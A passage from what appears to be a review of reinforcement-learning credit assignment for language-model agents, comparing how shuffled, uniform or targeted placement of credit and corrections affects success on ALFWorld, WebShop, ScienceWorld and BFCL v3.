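Ma and colleagues shuffled the credits among the actions in one ablation and used uniform credit in another. The table gives averages over three training seeds for a 7-billion-parameter model.

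| Credit for actions | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to the estimates | 92.0% | 82.4% | 48.9% |
| Shuffled | 90.8% | 82.5% | 44.9% |
| Uniform | 89.9% | 80.5% | 45.4% |

Shuffling lowered performance by 4.0 points on ScienceWorld, where the standard deviations between seeds were 0.8 and 1.0. It lowered performance by 1.2 points on ALFWorld, which is hard to distinguish from chance, and did not lower it on WebShop. Attempts in ScienceWorld can last 50 turns, compared with 15 in WebShop, so there may be more to gain from finding the right action. ALFWorld also allows 50 turns, but an agent that already succeeds more than 90% of the time has little room to improve.

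On WebShop, even the shuffled version scored 2.0 points higher than uniform credit. Correct placement can't explain that gain, and the cause is unclear.

FACTOR also divides each action's credit among its tokens, according to how much the environment's response changes a teacher's assessment of each token. Shuffling this distribution within each action lowered success by 1.7 points on ALFWorld and WebShop and by 3.3 on ScienceWorld. On ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, spreading an action's credit evenly over its tokens worked better than concentrating it on the wrong tokens.

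A test on single answers to mathematics problems is consistent with this. *STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to mark errors in wrong solutions, covering up to a quarter of the tokens, and applied self-distillation only to the marked tokens for the first 40 training steps. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, distillation on the marked errors worked better than distillation on the same share of tokens in random passages or in passages chosen to avoid the errors. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 60.2% with distillation on the marked errors, 57.7% with GRPO alone and 56.7% with distillation on every token.

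The same study also measured the effect on the correction directly, which is rare. In a small check, this time on the key passages of correct solutions, Wang and colleagues measured how training changed the log-probability of individual tokens compared with GRPO. Distilling only the key tokens raised their log-probabilities by 0.088 on average, and distilling every token raised them by 0.082. At least here, spreading the feedback over every token barely weakened the intended change, but it moved the other tokens' log-probabilities up and down much more.

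### Why random placement sometimes does no harm

The agent studies differ in several ways at once. "Cost of moving it" is the drop in success when the feedback went to other turns. A negative number means the moved version did slightly better.

| Study | What moved | Outcome credit on other turns | Training steps | Cost of moving it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Zhu | written correction | kept | 160 | 5.4 to 9.0 |
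| Jung and colleagues | measured bonus | kept | 100 | 4.2 to 5.5 |
| Ma and colleagues | estimated credit | kept on reasoning only | 150 | −0.1 to 4.0 |
| Zhou and colleagues, on BFCL v3 | the outcome credit itself | removed | 1 | −0.2 |

The disagreement doesn't seem to come from whether the feedback concerns failed or successful attempts. The place of feedback mattered both in ETRO, which moves corrections in failed attempts, and in PROVER, which moves bonuses in successful ones.

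In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, concentrating credit on a few turns removed the outcome credit from all the others, which may explain why it did worse than even credit. PROVER's random version added bonuses to arbitrary turns but kept the outcome credit, and it did about as well as GRPO. Losing outcome credit doesn't explain why Zhou's progress turns did no better than random ones, however, because both versions lost it in the same way.

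The choice of turns explains that better. Shuffling can only do damage if the original placement was good. Zhou and colleagues placed credit where the database changed, which may be far from the mistake, so moving it to a random turn loses little. PROVER and FACTOR instead rerun the task from intermediate points to estimate which actions changed the chance of success. This adds information that the original attempts didn't contain, and random placement discards it.

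There is some evidence against this explanation. When Zhou and colleagues used reference solutions to identify the correct lookups, concentrating credit on those lookups still did no better than spreading it evenly. But this test also covered only a single update, and it credited lookups that agreed with the solution without measuring how much each one mattered.

The length of training could matter too, but nobody has varied it separately. One update on a few dozen attempts may be too little to reveal the benefit of well-placed feedback. As training goes on, numerical credit on random turns should behave more like uniform credit. FACTOR's ScienceWorld result fits this prediction well, with 44.9% for shuffled credit and 45.4% for uniform credit, but its WebShop result fits less well.

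Numerical credit assigned to the wrong turn makes some harmless action slightly more or less likely, and these changes tend to cancel. A misplaced written correction can push the agent towards the same unsuitable action every time, and more training doesn't turn it into good advice. This may explain why moving a correction lowered WebShop scores by up to 9.0 points in Huang and Zhu's experiments, while shuffling numerical credit didn't lower them in Ma and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is loose because the studies used models of different sizes and methods that differ in other ways.

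### Two results on BFCL v3

The sharpest disagreement is between two studies that both used BFCL v3. HINT-SD trained on one to three turns per failure and clearly beat GRPO and full-trajectory distillation. Zhou and colleagues, however, found that giving credit to a few turns did worse than giving it to all of them.

Together, these two results show that narrow feedback neither always fails nor always wins on BFCL v3. An agent also doesn't need a signal on every necessary turn of every attempt, since HINT-SD gave no feedback on most turns and no outcome credit on any. Removing outcome credit therefore doesn't by itself make training fail, although it may do harm when nothing better replaces it. The studies used different models and selections of tasks, so these conclusions apply to the benchmark in general rather than to identical tests.

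Several explanations remain possible. HINT-SD's corrections specify what the agent should have done, which a redistributed reward can't do. Its reviewing model also reads the whole failed attempt, so it can identify a turn that changed nothing in the database. Yeo and colleagues trained for 15 epochs, while Zhou and colleagues used 32 attempts per update on BFCL v3. Over 15 epochs, feedback on one or two turns at a time can cover most of a task. The identified turns had an average position of 5.3, and a tenth came after turn 10.

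The results also don't contradict each other on the narrower question of where feedback is placed. Zhou and colleagues moved credit between turns and saw almost no difference. Yeo and colleagues never trained on random turns, so HINT-SD's success could come mostly from the content of its corrections. ETRO's results on WebShop make this less likely, because the same corrections did harm there when applied to the wrong turns.

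Comparing HINT-SD's chosen turns with random turns on BFCL v3, with and without outcome credit on all turns, would help decide between the remaining explanations. If random turns did nearly as well in both cases, the content of the corrections would explain HINT-SD's success. If random turns did badly only without outcome credit, the lack of a signal on the other turns would be the more likely problem.
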